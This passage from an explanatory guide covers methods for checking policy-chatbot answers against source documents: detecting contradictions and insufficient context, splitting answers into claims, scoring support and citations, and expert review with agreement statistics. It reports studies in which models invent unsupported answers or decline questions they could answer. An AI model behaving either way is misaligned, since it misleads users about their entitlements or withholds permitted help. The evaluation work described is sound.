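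Contradictions between documents were harder to find than those within one. On the local government's policies, the models used in the second stage found 82 to 94 percent of the contradictions within a document but only 55 to 59 percent of those between documents. A collection may therefore still contain contradictions even if such a tool finds none.

The paper's abstract also overstates CLASH's advantage over older methods. It reports that they reach an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at most 0.340. But in the detailed results, a conventional natural language inference model scores 0.611 on the local government's policies and 0.469 on the university's, while CLASH scores 0.840 and 0.869. The false-alarm counts leave out cases where the system matched a planted clause with an unrelated real one, so they may not predict how many false alarms an organisation would get.

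The method also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's rules and two in the US Defense Department's civilian personnel policies. In one, two university policies require different forms for the same discrimination report. A more debatable one is in a university regulation that requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive any pay increase, but guarantees those returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases granted while they were away. The two requirements may be compatible, since an employee who has returned is in pay status again.

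When two clauses give different answers, the checker should not simply use the one that agrees with the chatbot. The record should include:

- both clauses, with their documents, versions and section numbers
- the situation in which they give different answers
- any rule on which clause takes precedence, and where that rule comes from

If the employer's rules give the leave policy precedence over guides, the 14-day limit governs and an answer of "28 days" is contradicted. If no rule settles the matter, the checker should record a conflict instead of one of the three usual verdicts, and refer it to whoever is responsible for the policies. The chatbot can still give a useful answer by reporting that the policy gives 14 days and the guide gives 28, and suggesting asking within 14 days, which satisfies both.

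### Whether the document contains an answer

A policy document can apply to a case and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the text given to a model as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that text. Sufficiency depends only on the question and the text, so a checker can judge it before the model answers and without knowing the right answer.

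Text can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use a question that asks which laboratory had the room 404 that the web's "404" error is supposedly named after. A passage explaining that the error means a server cannot find a page is on topic but does not name a laboratory. Text can also be insufficient because it allows more than one answer. Joren and colleagues give the example of "Ali lives in Paris", which does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

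Joren and colleagues prompted a model to judge whether a text was sufficient to answer a question. The model first listed the intermediate questions it would need to answer, including any about assumptions hidden in the original question, then answered them and made its judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 test items.

Text that is sufficient to answer a question may still give the wrong answer. An outdated leave policy is sufficient for the question about the grandmother, because it contains a definite answer. A judge can also overlook a missing exception. If a search misses section 7, as in the earlier example, a judge who sees only sections 1 to 4 could reasonably call them sufficient, because they appear to rule out leave for a grandmother. For policies, the checker should therefore judge sufficiency against the whole governing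 document.

### Whether models decline when the answer is missing

The models that Joren and colleagues tested in 2024 often answered questions that human annotators had marked as lacking sufficient text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 50 percent of these questions and answered 40 percent wrongly. GPT-4o declined 62 percent and answered 15 percent wrongly. Insufficient text can be worse than no text. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions when it had no text and 66.1 percent when it had insufficient text. They suggest that having any text makes a model more confident.

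Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, provide a way to run this test on an organisation's own documents. Their software, KnowOrNot, works as follows:

1. A model breaks the documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each.
2. The software removes questions that are too similar, so that each answer should depend on only one fact.
3. It takes one question and answer out of the collection and asks the chatbot that question, with the rest of the collection still available.
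4. Another model judges whether the chatbot declined to answer.

Since the answer is no longer in the collection, the chatbot should decline to answer. The second step has to work well, because if another entry implies the answer, the test will penalise a chatbot that answers correctly.

Foo and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o with 331 questions about Singapore's immigration services, pension system, health insurance and driving rules. With a basic prompt and no text, the model declined to answer only 1.8 percent of the time. It declined 60.7 percent of the time when it was told to rely strictly on the text and given five related entries found by search, and 49.2 percent when it was given the same strict prompt with the whole remaining collection. In every set-up, at most about a third of the answers it gave were even partly correct, so its general knowledge was a poor substitute for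 the missing policy.

Results from 2026 differ on how much instructions help. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 small open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0 to 99.3 percent of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7 percent of those that had it. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that many models supplied plausible content with no basis in the evidence, and that some declined questions they could have answered.

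In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested an added instruction that told models to answer only from the reference material and to point out any part of the question the material did not cover. The test used three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration, with material that often covered only one or two of the parts. The instruction cut the rate of unsupported claims on the uncovered parts from 71 percent to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 90 to 6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. When a stronger model judged the same responses, the rates with the instruction were 2 percent for Haiku and 9 percent for Llama.

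The difference is more likely to come from the test material than from the size of the models. Several of the models tested by Chen and colleagues were about as large as Llama 3.1 8B and still answered more than 60 percent of the questions they should have declined. Their test deliberately used passages that looked as if they might contain the answer, whereas Mohammadi used short texts and only 30 cases. An employer should therefore test its instruction on its own policies, including questions where a neighbouring section looks relevant.

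Instructing a model to decline is less useful when the text contains a wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one. According to Mohammadi's summary, the instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. An outdated policy has the same effect as the altered passage. Nothing in its text shows that the rule has changed, so the employer has to keep old versions out of the collection or label them clearly.

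### Silence, ambiguity and discretion

A policy can fail to give a definite answer in several ways, and the right reply depends on which. Suppose the leave policy also contains the sentence "A manager may grant further unpaid leave."

| Situation | Example question | Reply the policy supports |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: the policy does not address the point | "Do I need to provide a death certificate?" | The policy does not mention one. |
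| Ambiguity: the policy addresses the point, but its wording allows more than one reading | "My stepmother died. Can I take 5 days?" | It depends on whether "parent" includes a step-parent, which the policy does not make clear. |
| Discretion: the policy leaves the decision to someone | "Can I have another week off?" | You can ask your manager, who may grant unpaid leave. |
| Missing fact: the policy is clear, but the question leaves out something it depends on | "My brother died. What leave am I due?" | Up to 5 days' paid leave, if you have at least 12 months' service. |

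It is easy to confuse a policy that is silent on a question with one that answers "no". The policy does not mention aunts, but Section 3 gives a complete list of immediate family and no other section provides leave for an aunt, so the policy as a whole supports the answer that it gives no paid leave when an aunt dies. The policy is silent about death certificates because it has no complete list of the evidence an employee must provide. Before recording that the policy is silent, the checker should also look for another governing document that covers the point, such as a procedure for requesting leave.

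When a clause is ambiguous, the checker should write down each reading and the answer that follows from it. The stepmother question has two possible answers, and the people responsible for the policy need to choose between them. They can then add their decision to the policy so that later answers can rely on it. A clause that gives a manager discretion doesn't need this correction, because the policy deliberately leaves the outcome open. The manager can grant one request and refuse the next without contradicting the policy.

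Models tend to turn discretion into a rule. In Mohammadi's test, most of the errors that remained after the added instruction overstated the source. For example, material stating that many job sites prohibit bots led to a flat "No". Similarly, a chatbot might turn "a manager may grant further unpaid leave" into "you can take further unpaid leave". The checker should mark that claim as not addressed, because the policy establishes only that the employee can ask.

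CliniCARE-Bench tests a similar distinction. Besides "yes" and "no", an agent can answer that the patient's record lacks the necessary data, or that the data are there but medically ambiguous. When one of these last two answers was correct, the 16 systems gave a definite "yes" or "no" 21 to 55 percent of the time. They made the opposite error, declining to decide a case that had a definite answer, 7 to 17 percent of the time. In one case, the record showed no sample of the patient's abdominal fluid, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection there. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of those said there was no infection.

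## Splitting an answer into claims and judging each one

An answer about a policy usually makes several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong, even within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, compared ChatGPT's biographies with Wikipedia and found that 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. One verdict on the whole answer would not show which part to fix, so the usual method is to split the answer into claims and judge each one against the policy document.

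### The steps

The steps are the same whether a person or a program does the checking:

1. Split the answer into claims, keeping each rule together with its conditions.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the question or the rest of the answer.
3. Drop anything that needs no support, such as a greeting or a condolence.
4. Find every passage that bears on the claim, including definitions, exceptions and general conditions in other parts of the document.
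5. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
6. Record the clause that decides the verdict. If the document does not address the claim, record the sections that came closest.

The second step is the same rewriting that the "according to" test requires. *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin et al., 2025) also uses it to find the exact words that support a claim. For example, it changes "They" to "Consumers" in "They deserve to know what they are eating" before searching the sources.

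In the third step, advice is harder to classify than greetings. Mohammadi counts advice as a claim only if it states a fact, so "You could speak to HR" needs no support, but "HR can extend the deadline" does. Hedged claims, such as "I'm not certain, but it's usually 3 days", also need support.

The record in the last step should include evidence against a claim as well as evidence for it. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 30 people looked for contradictions between answers and their sources. They found 27.9 percent of the contradictions when the answers cited whole documents, and 51.9 percent when the system pointed out both supporting and contradicting sentences. Pointing out only the supporting sentences did not help (23.4 percent), perhaps because it made the answers look fully checked.

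### A worked example

The employee with two years' service asks again what leave she is due after her grandmother's death on Monday. This time the chatbot replies: "I'm sorry for your loss. With two years' service, you qualify for paid leave. You can take up to 5 days. You must ask for it within 14 days of the death, and your manager has to approve it."

After dropping the condolence, the checker has four claims:

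| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Verdict | Clause relied on |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with two years' service has enough service for paid bereavement leave. | Supported | Section 1 requires 12 months. |
| An employee whose grandmother has died can take up to 5 days' paid leave. | Contradicted | Section 3 leaves grandparents out of "immediate family", and section 7 gives 1 day. |
| The employee must request the leave within 14 days of the death. | Supported | Section 4 sets this limit. |
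| The employee's manager must approve the leave. | Not addressed | Section 4 requires a request, but no section says who decides on it. |

The policy doesn't support the fourth claim, because it doesn't say that anyone may refuse a request that meets its conditions, or that the manager is the one who can. The claim seems plausible because people usually make requests to someone who can refuse them.

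The checker can now calculate two scores. The support rate is the share of claims that the source document supports:

support rate = supported claims ÷ claims that need support = 2/4

Completeness is the share of the points required by the question that the answer gives. This question requires three: that she has enough service, that she can take 1 day, and that she must ask within 14 days. The answer gives the first and the third:

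completeness = required points given ÷ required points = 2/3

The answer as a whole is not grounded, because two of its claims lack support.

### How the scores can mislead

Min and colleagues popularised the support rate as a way to score long answers. They calculated it for each biography a model wrote and averaged the results, which gave 58.3 percent for the ChatGPT of early 2023. They say the score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. Policies often don't, since their wording can be ambiguous and two policies can conflict.

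The assumption that all claims are equally important causes the most trouble. In the worked example, the second and fourth claims each count as one claim in four, even though the second could lead the employee to take four days more than she is due, while the fourth would probably lead to no more than a conversation with her manager. Adding facts nobody asked for can also raise the support rate. If the chatbot had also repeated the list in section 3, a checker could split this into four supported claims (spouse or partner, parent, child and sibling), and the support rate would rise from 2/4 to 6/8.

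A reply that consists only of "You must request leave within 14 days of the death" has a support rate of 100 percent, although it omits how much leave the employee can take. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score rewards models for giving less information. The score also excludes prompts that a model declines to answer.

The short reply would score only 1/3 on completeness because it gives one of the three required points, but adding false claims doesn't lower the score. If the chatbot corrected 5 days to 1 day and kept the claim about the manager, its answer would score 3/3 on completeness and still be ungrounded. A chatbot could get full marks on both scores by pasting in the entire policy, leaving the employee to work out the answer herself.

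The overall verdict treats all ungrounded answers alike. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two biographies, one with 66.7 percent of its claims supported and the other with 10 percent, which both fail an all-or-nothing test. For a policy chatbot, it therefore makes sense to report all three results and to list any contradicted claim about an entitlement separately, so that it isn't lost in an average.

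### Answers that mislead by omission

Suppose an employee with eight months' service asks what leave he can take after his father's death. The chatbot replies: "The policy gives up to 5 days' paid leave on the death of an immediate family member. A parent counts as immediate family. You must request leave within 14 days of the death." Sections 2, 3 and 4 support these claims almost word for word, so the support rate is 100 percent. But the employee is not entitled to paid leave, because section 1 requires 12 months' service.

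In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) call evidence an "undercutter" if it seems to support a claim until the reader considers a missing condition or the surrounding context. They say their own checking method does not solve this problem.

One remedy is to add the claim the answer implies. Someone who asks what leave he can take and gets this reply will conclude that he can take up to 5 days. The checker should add the claim "An employee with eight months' service can take up to 5 days' paid leave when his father dies", which section 1 contradicts.

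The other remedy is to use the question and the policy to list the points the answer must cover before reading it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from clinical notes. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether language models scored the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, eight ways of prompting the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

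Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. The model did better when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two versions flagged only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. People may have less trouble finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

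### Citation precision and recall

Some chatbots cite a passage for each statement, and a checker can score those citations too. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark with two measures for this. Citation recall measures whether the cited passages support the statements, and citation precision measures whether the citations contribute to that support. Document precision and recall instead measure whether an answer cites the documents that govern the question.

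Let *C* be the set of passages cited for a statement *s*. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the passages *P*, read together, entail *s*, and 0 if they do not. Then:

- The recall of *s* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it does not support the statement alone, and the other citations support the statement without it.
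- The precision of *c* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The scores for the whole answer are averages:

citation recall = sum of the recall of each statement ÷ number of statements

citation precision = sum of the precision of each citation ÷ number of citations

Suppose an answer has two statements. The first is "Employees need 12 months' service and can take 1 day's paid leave when a grandparent dies", citing sections 1, 4 and 7. The second is "They must request it within 14 days of the death", with no citation. Sections 1 and 7 together entail the first statement, so its recall is 1. Removing either section leaves the statement unsupported, so both citations have a precision of 1. Section 4 is about the deadline, and removing it changes nothing, so its precision is 0. The second statement has a recall of 0 because it cites nothing, even though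 section 4 supports it. The answer's citation recall is therefore 1/2 and its citation precision is 2/3.

Gao and colleagues point out that the definition of an irrelevant citation doesn't account for partial support. Suppose the first statement cited section 7 and a staff newsletter that mentions both the 12 months and the 1 day. Section 7 supports only half of the statement and the newsletter supports all of it, so the checker would penalise the policy citation as irrelevant and accept the newsletter.

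An answer can score perfectly on both measures without being grounded, because a condition or exception can lie outside the cited passages. Copying also scores well. When Gao and colleagues returned the top search result as the answer and cited it, the citation scores were almost perfect.

Citation scores can still reveal problems that correctness tests miss. In one experiment, ChatGPT gave 40.4 percent of the expected short answers when it wrote from five retrieved passages, and 38.3 percent when it wrote from memory and software added the citations afterwards. Citation recall was 73.6 percent with the retrieved passages and 26.7 percent with the citations added afterwards.

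### What a checker may infer

Besides the common knowledge that the "according to" test allows, a checker can usually rely on three things to get from the policy to a claim:

- **Arithmetic.** If the grandmother died on 2 March, section 4 supports "You must request leave by 16 March", assuming that the 14 days start the day after the death.
- **Definitions.** Section 3 supports "Your brother counts as immediate family", because a brother is a sibling.
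- **Facts supplied by the user.** The claim that the employee has enough service depends on her statement that she has worked there for two years. The record should say so, because the verdict would change if she were mistaken.

The checker can use background knowledge to understand the policy's words and the facts of the case, but should not use it to add a rule that the policy doesn't contain, such as a requirement for a death certificate.

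Some automatic measures are too strict about inference. The faithfulness score in RAGAS, a widely used open-source library, is based on the share of an answer's statements that the supplied text supports. Mohammadi ran it on 20 hand-labelled responses, and none received a perfect score, not even the five Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

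*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were similarly strict when checking claims about scientific papers. The researchers inspected 150 errors on claims known to be supported because they were taken directly from the papers. In 83 of these, the model had found the right passage but did not rate the claim as fully supported because the passage did not repeat some detail exactly. A checker who rejected "two weeks" because section 4 says "14 days" would be making the same mistake.

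A judge can also be too lenient, especially when an answer states a rule slightly more strongly than the source does. In one of Mohammadi's examples, the source says most programmes require an English test score of 6.5, and the answer says the score needed is 6.5. Mohammadi counts this as an unsupported claim, along with changing "may" to "will" or "most" to "all". A paraphrase that keeps the meaning is fine.

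### How splitting goes wrong

The early splitting methods worked on biographies, which consist largely of simple statements about one person. Rules with conditions are harder to split. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) applied the FActScore method to a sentence saying that if some medical tests are rare or uncommon, "they may recommend that you see a specialist". The method produced three claims: that the tests are rare, that the tests are uncommon, and that "they" may recommend a specialist. The original sentence asserts neither of the first two, and the third has lost its condition.

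The same thing could happen to "If you have 12 months' service, you can take 1 day's leave". Splitting it into "You have 12 months' service" and "You can take 1 day's leave" turns one correct rule into two claims that may both be false for the employee who asked.

Huang and colleagues wrote a new prompt for splitting medical answers into claims, with instructions and examples for handling conditions. On three chatbot responses, 22.7 percent of the claims from FActScore had lost a condition or qualifier, compared with 10.3 percent of those from the new prompt, but three responses are too few for a reliable estimate. In a larger test on 300 responses, FActScore produced an average of 28.6 claims per response, the new prompt 13.6 and another method, VeriScore, 3.9. Because the number of claims depends so much on the method, support rates are comparable only if the same method split the answers.

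Claims can also become too small to judge separately. Dey and Collomosse tested a rigid method that breaks a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence for each part. For example, an answer might claim that an employee can take up to 5 days' paid leave when a grandparent dies. If section 1 mentions paid leave, section 2 mentions 5 days and section 7 mentions the death of a grandparent, every part has a match even though no section supports the combination.

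In 10 of Dey and Collomosse's 12 comparisons, this method was less accurate than asking the model about the whole claim. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 88.7 to 61.1 percent. They then added a step that checks the evidence against the full claim before reaching a verdict, which raised accuracy in that case to 78.7 percent. Across the ten comparisons, the step recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A checker should likewise judge the whole claim after judging its parts.

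Splitting too little causes a different error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports, in an analysis of mistakes, that the model tended to accept an unsplit statement when the evidence supported only some of its parts.

### Deciding how far to split

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that there is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. A sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags contains one claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". They therefore judge a splitting method by whether its claims follow from the original text, cover everything verifiable in it, and keep the context they need.

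By their test, missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. A checker might accept "Employees can take up to 5 days' paid leave" because of section 2. Adding "when a grandparent dies" makes the claim false, so those words belong in the claim. The day of the death can be left out because it wouldn't change the verdict.

The Claimify method works through an answer one sentence at a time. A language model first removes anything that nobody could verify. It then tries to resolve any ambiguity using the question and the nearby sentences. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims and puts any added context in square brackets.

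Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other splitting methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using a language model for most of the grading. They found that 99.0 percent of Claimify's claims followed from the original text, compared with 89.1 to 99.2 percent for the other methods. VeriScore had the highest figure, partly because it extracted less. It covered 56.1 percent of the verifiable details, while Claimify covered 87.6 percent.

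If Claimify cannot resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, it discards the sentence. This avoids checking a claim the writer never meant to make, but it is wrong for a policy chatbot, because the employee will still read the sentence. The checker should record the ambiguous sentence as a fault in the answer, much as the "according to" test fails a reply that is too unclear to rewrite.

Models now split simple text into claims very well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 responses, some of which were biographies. Only one claim misstated the response, 13 could not be understood on their own, and the model had missed three claims. There is less evidence about how well models split text full of conditions and exceptions, which policy answers tend to contain.

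Splitting an answer well does not guarantee better verdicts. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* by checking Twitter rumours against news articles. Judging each rumour whole gave an F1 score of 0.564. Splitting it and matching each part with its own evidence raised the score to 0.627. On another dataset, where the model saw all the evidence again after each part, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

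The researchers conclude that splitting helps when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The verdicts seem at least as important as the evidence. In the test that scored 0.627, the model received both matched evidence and the correct verdict for every part. With the same evidence but no verdicts, it scored 0.549, slightly worse than without splitting.

*CREDENCE* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that the best size for a claim also depends on what will check it. Chu and colleagues prefer to check whole sentences, since people read and write in sentences and splitting them introduces errors. For policy answers, a reasonable compromise is to start with sentences and split one only if its parts could get different verdicts. For example, "You must ask for it within 14 days of the death, and your manager has to approve it" needs splitting, because the policy supports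 the first half and does not address the second. "If you have 12 months' service, you can take 1 day's leave" does not need splitting.

### Other sets of verdicts

Some checkers use more than three verdicts. Peerify, which checks reviewers' comments on scientific papers against the papers themselves, has four. Applied to the leave policy, they would work roughly as follows:

| Verdict in Peerify | Meaning | Example |
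|---|---|---|
| Supported | The document fully backs the claim. | "You must request leave within 14 days of the death." |
| Partially supported | The document backs only a qualified or incomplete version. | "Any employee can take a day's paid leave when a grandparent dies." |
| Not supported | The document contradicts the claim, or what the claim describes is demonstrably absent. | "You can take 5 days when a grandparent dies." |
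| Not determined | The document does not contain enough information to settle the claim either way. | "Your manager must approve the leave." |

The last two overlap because the policy has no rule about managers' approval, so a checker could also mark the final example as not supported. Using "contradicted" and "not addressed" as separate labels avoids this. It is also more useful to whoever corrects the answer, since they need to replace a contradicted claim with the policy's actual rule but usually need to remove a claim the policy doesn't address.

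The argument for a "partially supported" label is that many claims are nearly right. Min and colleagues rejected the label because its meaning can be subjective, so annotators may disagree. In Peerify, two trained annotators who labelled 300 claims agreed almost perfectly. But when Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues compared the final human labels with automated ones, 20 of the 29 disagreements involved "partially supported".

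Mohammadi had a similar experience after adding a verdict for answers that are correct but include an extra unsupported claim. Mohammadi's labels matched a judging model's on 28 of 30 answers before the change and on 18 of 30 in a new sample after it. Some of the disagreements came from Mohammadi's own labelling errors, and others were borderline cases.

For policy answers, "partially supported" works best as a sign that the claim needs more work, because the label doesn't show which part is wrong. In the table's example, the policy supports a day's paid leave when a grandparent dies, but section 1 contradicts "any employee". The checker no longer needs the label after recording both points.

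Peerify also shows how much a verdict can depend on the text used to check a claim. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues labelled the same 800 claims twice, once from the paper and once from its authors' replies to the reviewer. The two labels matched for only 175 claims. They marked 359 claims "not determined" when the evidence was the paper and 84 when it was the replies. A verdict on a policy answer should therefore include the name and version of the document it was based on.

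A separate verdict of "ambiguous" is useful for claims that depend on unclear wording, such as whether "parent" includes a step-parent. "Not addressed" would be misleading for such a claim, because section 3 addresses the subject. Tools that translate a policy into formal logic have a related verdict, "satisfiable", for claims that could be true or false under the rules.

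## How subject-matter experts check an answer

Any careful reader can check most claims against a policy, but judging some claims requires knowledge that the policy doesn't contain. A subject-matter expert knows the policy and how it is used well enough to say what it means in a given case. For the leave policy, this could be the HR officer who handles leave requests or the person who drafted the policy.

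### What experts can settle

Experts can often settle what a term means. Section 2 of the leave policy gives "up to 5 days' paid leave" without specifying whether weekends count. Suppose the chatbot tells an employee whose father has died that he can be away from Thursday to the following Wednesday. That is five working days but seven calendar days, so a reader with only the policy could not tell whether it supports the answer. An HR officer may know that the employer counts all leave in working days, and may be able to point to the payroll rule that establishes this.

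Experts also know about customary exceptions. HR might routinely accept late requests from employees who were abroad when a relative died, even though section 4 makes no exception to the 14-day limit. An answer that gives only the limit is supported by the policy, but an employee who returns on day 16 could wrongly conclude that it is too late to ask.

In law, a checker also needs to know which authority prevails. Magesh and colleagues examined a Lexis+ AI response that describes a Missouri law against unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land, and cites *Byrd v. State*. The Missouri Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional in that case, though a reader who searched the opinion for the law's terms would find them. Another response, from Westlaw's tool, states that the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a matter of federal law. A lawyer would know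 without opening either case that this is impossible. An employer's policies have a simpler hierarchy, but someone still has to know whether the leave policy takes precedence over a managers' guide.

### Where knowledge misleads experts

The same knowledge can lead an expert to the wrong verdict. Suppose the chatbot replies, "You will need to provide a death certificate." An HR officer who knows that the payroll office asks for one may mark the claim as supported, although the policy does not mention certificates. Passing an unsupported claim like this is a false approval. The officer would make the opposite error, a false rejection, by marking the supported claim "You must request leave within 14 days of the death" as contradicted because HR sometimes accepts late requests.

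The person who drafted the policy may be especially likely to approve an unsupported answer, because they remember what they meant. If they intended "parent" to include step-parents, the answer "You can take 5 days when your stepmother dies" will look supported to them. But an employee has only the wording, which doesn't make clear whether step-parents count.

People who know a subject well also add facts to what they write without noticing. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a news article about Blackpool, an English football club. The fact that the club was bottom of its division appeared in the highlights published with the article, but not in the article itself. They suspect the journalist assumed sports readers would already know. Highlights like these serve as reference summaries in a widely used dataset. Annotators checked 200 of them and found that their articles fully supported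 only 54 percent of the ones the annotators could understand.

Experts may still use what they know to interpret a rule, but not to add one. For example, an expert who counts leave in working days is interpreting a word in section 2, so they can rely on that reading and record where it comes from.

### A protocol for expert checking

An organisation can make use of what experts know, and still get reliable verdicts on support, by following these steps:

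1. Write criteria for each verdict, with examples of borderline claims, and try them out on a small batch of answers.
2. Show the expert the question and the answer without the policy, and ask whether the answer is clear.
3. Show the policy beside the answer, and ask whether it supports each claim.
4. Require a clause reference for every "supported" or "contradicted" verdict.
5. Ask separately whether each claim is true, as far as the expert knows.
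6. Have at least two experts judge each answer without seeing each other's verdicts.
7. Hide which model, or which version of the chatbot, wrote the answer.
8. Have another person settle any disagreements, and keep the original verdicts.

The question about truth lets experts record what they know. For the claim about the death certificate, the HR officer would enter "not addressed" under support and "true" under truth. The employer would then know to add the requirement to the policy. For the 14-day limit, the officer would enter "supported" and note that HR makes exceptions. Experts should answer both questions even for a claim they know to be false, so the employer can tell whether the error came from the policy.

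Having to cite a clause discourages experts from judging an answer from memory. Someone who handles leave requests every week will be tempted not to reread the policy, but when they look for a clause about death certificates to cite, they will find that there isn't one. If two experts disagree, their citations also show whether one of them overlooked a section.

The policy text should appear beside the answer, because checking it through a link alone takes too much effort. Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, describe a tool that answers questions about climate laws and policies from documents that average 80 pages. They argue that many people won't compare an answer with its source if doing so is laborious, so their tool displays the cited passages beside the answer and highlights the ones relevant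 to each statement.

An expert needs to see more than the cited passages. When Juhasz and colleagues asked two experts to rate how relevant single passages were to a question, the experts found that some passages made little sense alone. A passage might refer to "the minister" without identifying which one, or come from a national plan without naming the country. The experts also marked some headings as relevant because they suggested that useful text was nearby. For the leave policy, the display should open at the cited section but let the expert scroll through the rest, since section 7 could change a verdict based on section 2.

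Hiding the model's identity matters most when an organisation compares an old version of its chatbot with a new one. An expert who expects the new version to be better may judge its borderline claims more leniently.

The person who settles disagreements between experts should record what caused them. If one expert missed a clause, only the verdict needs correcting, but if the experts read the criteria differently, the criteria need rewriting. Sometimes both experts have read the policy carefully and it allows two answers, in which case choosing a verdict by majority vote would hide a fault in the policy.

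### Measuring agreement between experts

Before relying on experts' verdicts, an organisation should find out how often the experts agree. Magesh and colleagues measured agreement to test whether their written criteria were clear enough for someone else to apply. After three people had graded the legal tools' responses, a fourth graded a random sample of 48 that covered every tool and type of question. The fourth grader worked only from the written criteria, without seeing the earlier grades or discussing the work with the other graders. The fourth grader's overall result (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) matched the original for 85.4 percent of the sample, and Cohen's kappa was 0.77.

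Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. The two figures from the legal study imply that chance agreement was about 37 percent, so the graders agreed much more often than chance would predict. The sample was small, so the 85.4 percent agreement has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

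Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two experts judge the same 100 claims, with these results:

| | Expert B: supported | Expert B: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: supported | 92 | 3 |
| Expert A: not supported | 3 | 2 |

The experts agree on 94 of the 100 claims. Each marks 95 percent of them as supported, so by chance they would both choose "supported" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the time, and both choose "not supported" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5 percent:

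kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

Such a low value reflects a real problem, though people sometimes dismiss it as a quirk of the formula. Each expert rejected five claims, and only two of these were the same. If the employer wanted a list of faulty claims to correct, each expert's list would include three claims that the other's did not.

da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, ran into this effect while building a system that finds related research papers. A model had summarised each paper in short statements about its problems, methods, results and contributions. Three raters scored a sample of these statements from 1 to 5 for how well the paper supported them, and gave a one-sentence reason for each score. All three gave at least 4 to 35 of the 40 statements that they had in common. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters,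 was only 0.30. It was 0.25 when the researchers considered only whether each score was at least 4.

da Silva and colleagues attribute the low values to the shortage of unsupported statements, and prefer a measure called Gwet's AC1, which was 0.91. AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement. For two verdicts, the estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of claims that the raters mark as supported. In the example with 100 claims, this gives 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent instead of 90.5 percent, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.93.

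The researchers are right that careful raters can still produce a low alpha. But a high AC1 does not show that the raters could recognise an unsupported statement. The published figures imply that the three raters were split on all five remaining statements, so they never all scored the same statement below 4. The study is good evidence that most of the statements were grounded, but it provides little evidence about whether these raters would agree on which ones were not.

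Changing the sample is more informative than changing the formula. If half the claims are unsupported, chance agreement is only about 50 percent, and experts who agree on 94 percent of claims have a kappa of 0.88. An employer can get closer to this balance by adding claims it knows are unsupported. These extra claims test the experts, so the employer should leave them out when it calculates the chatbot's error rate.

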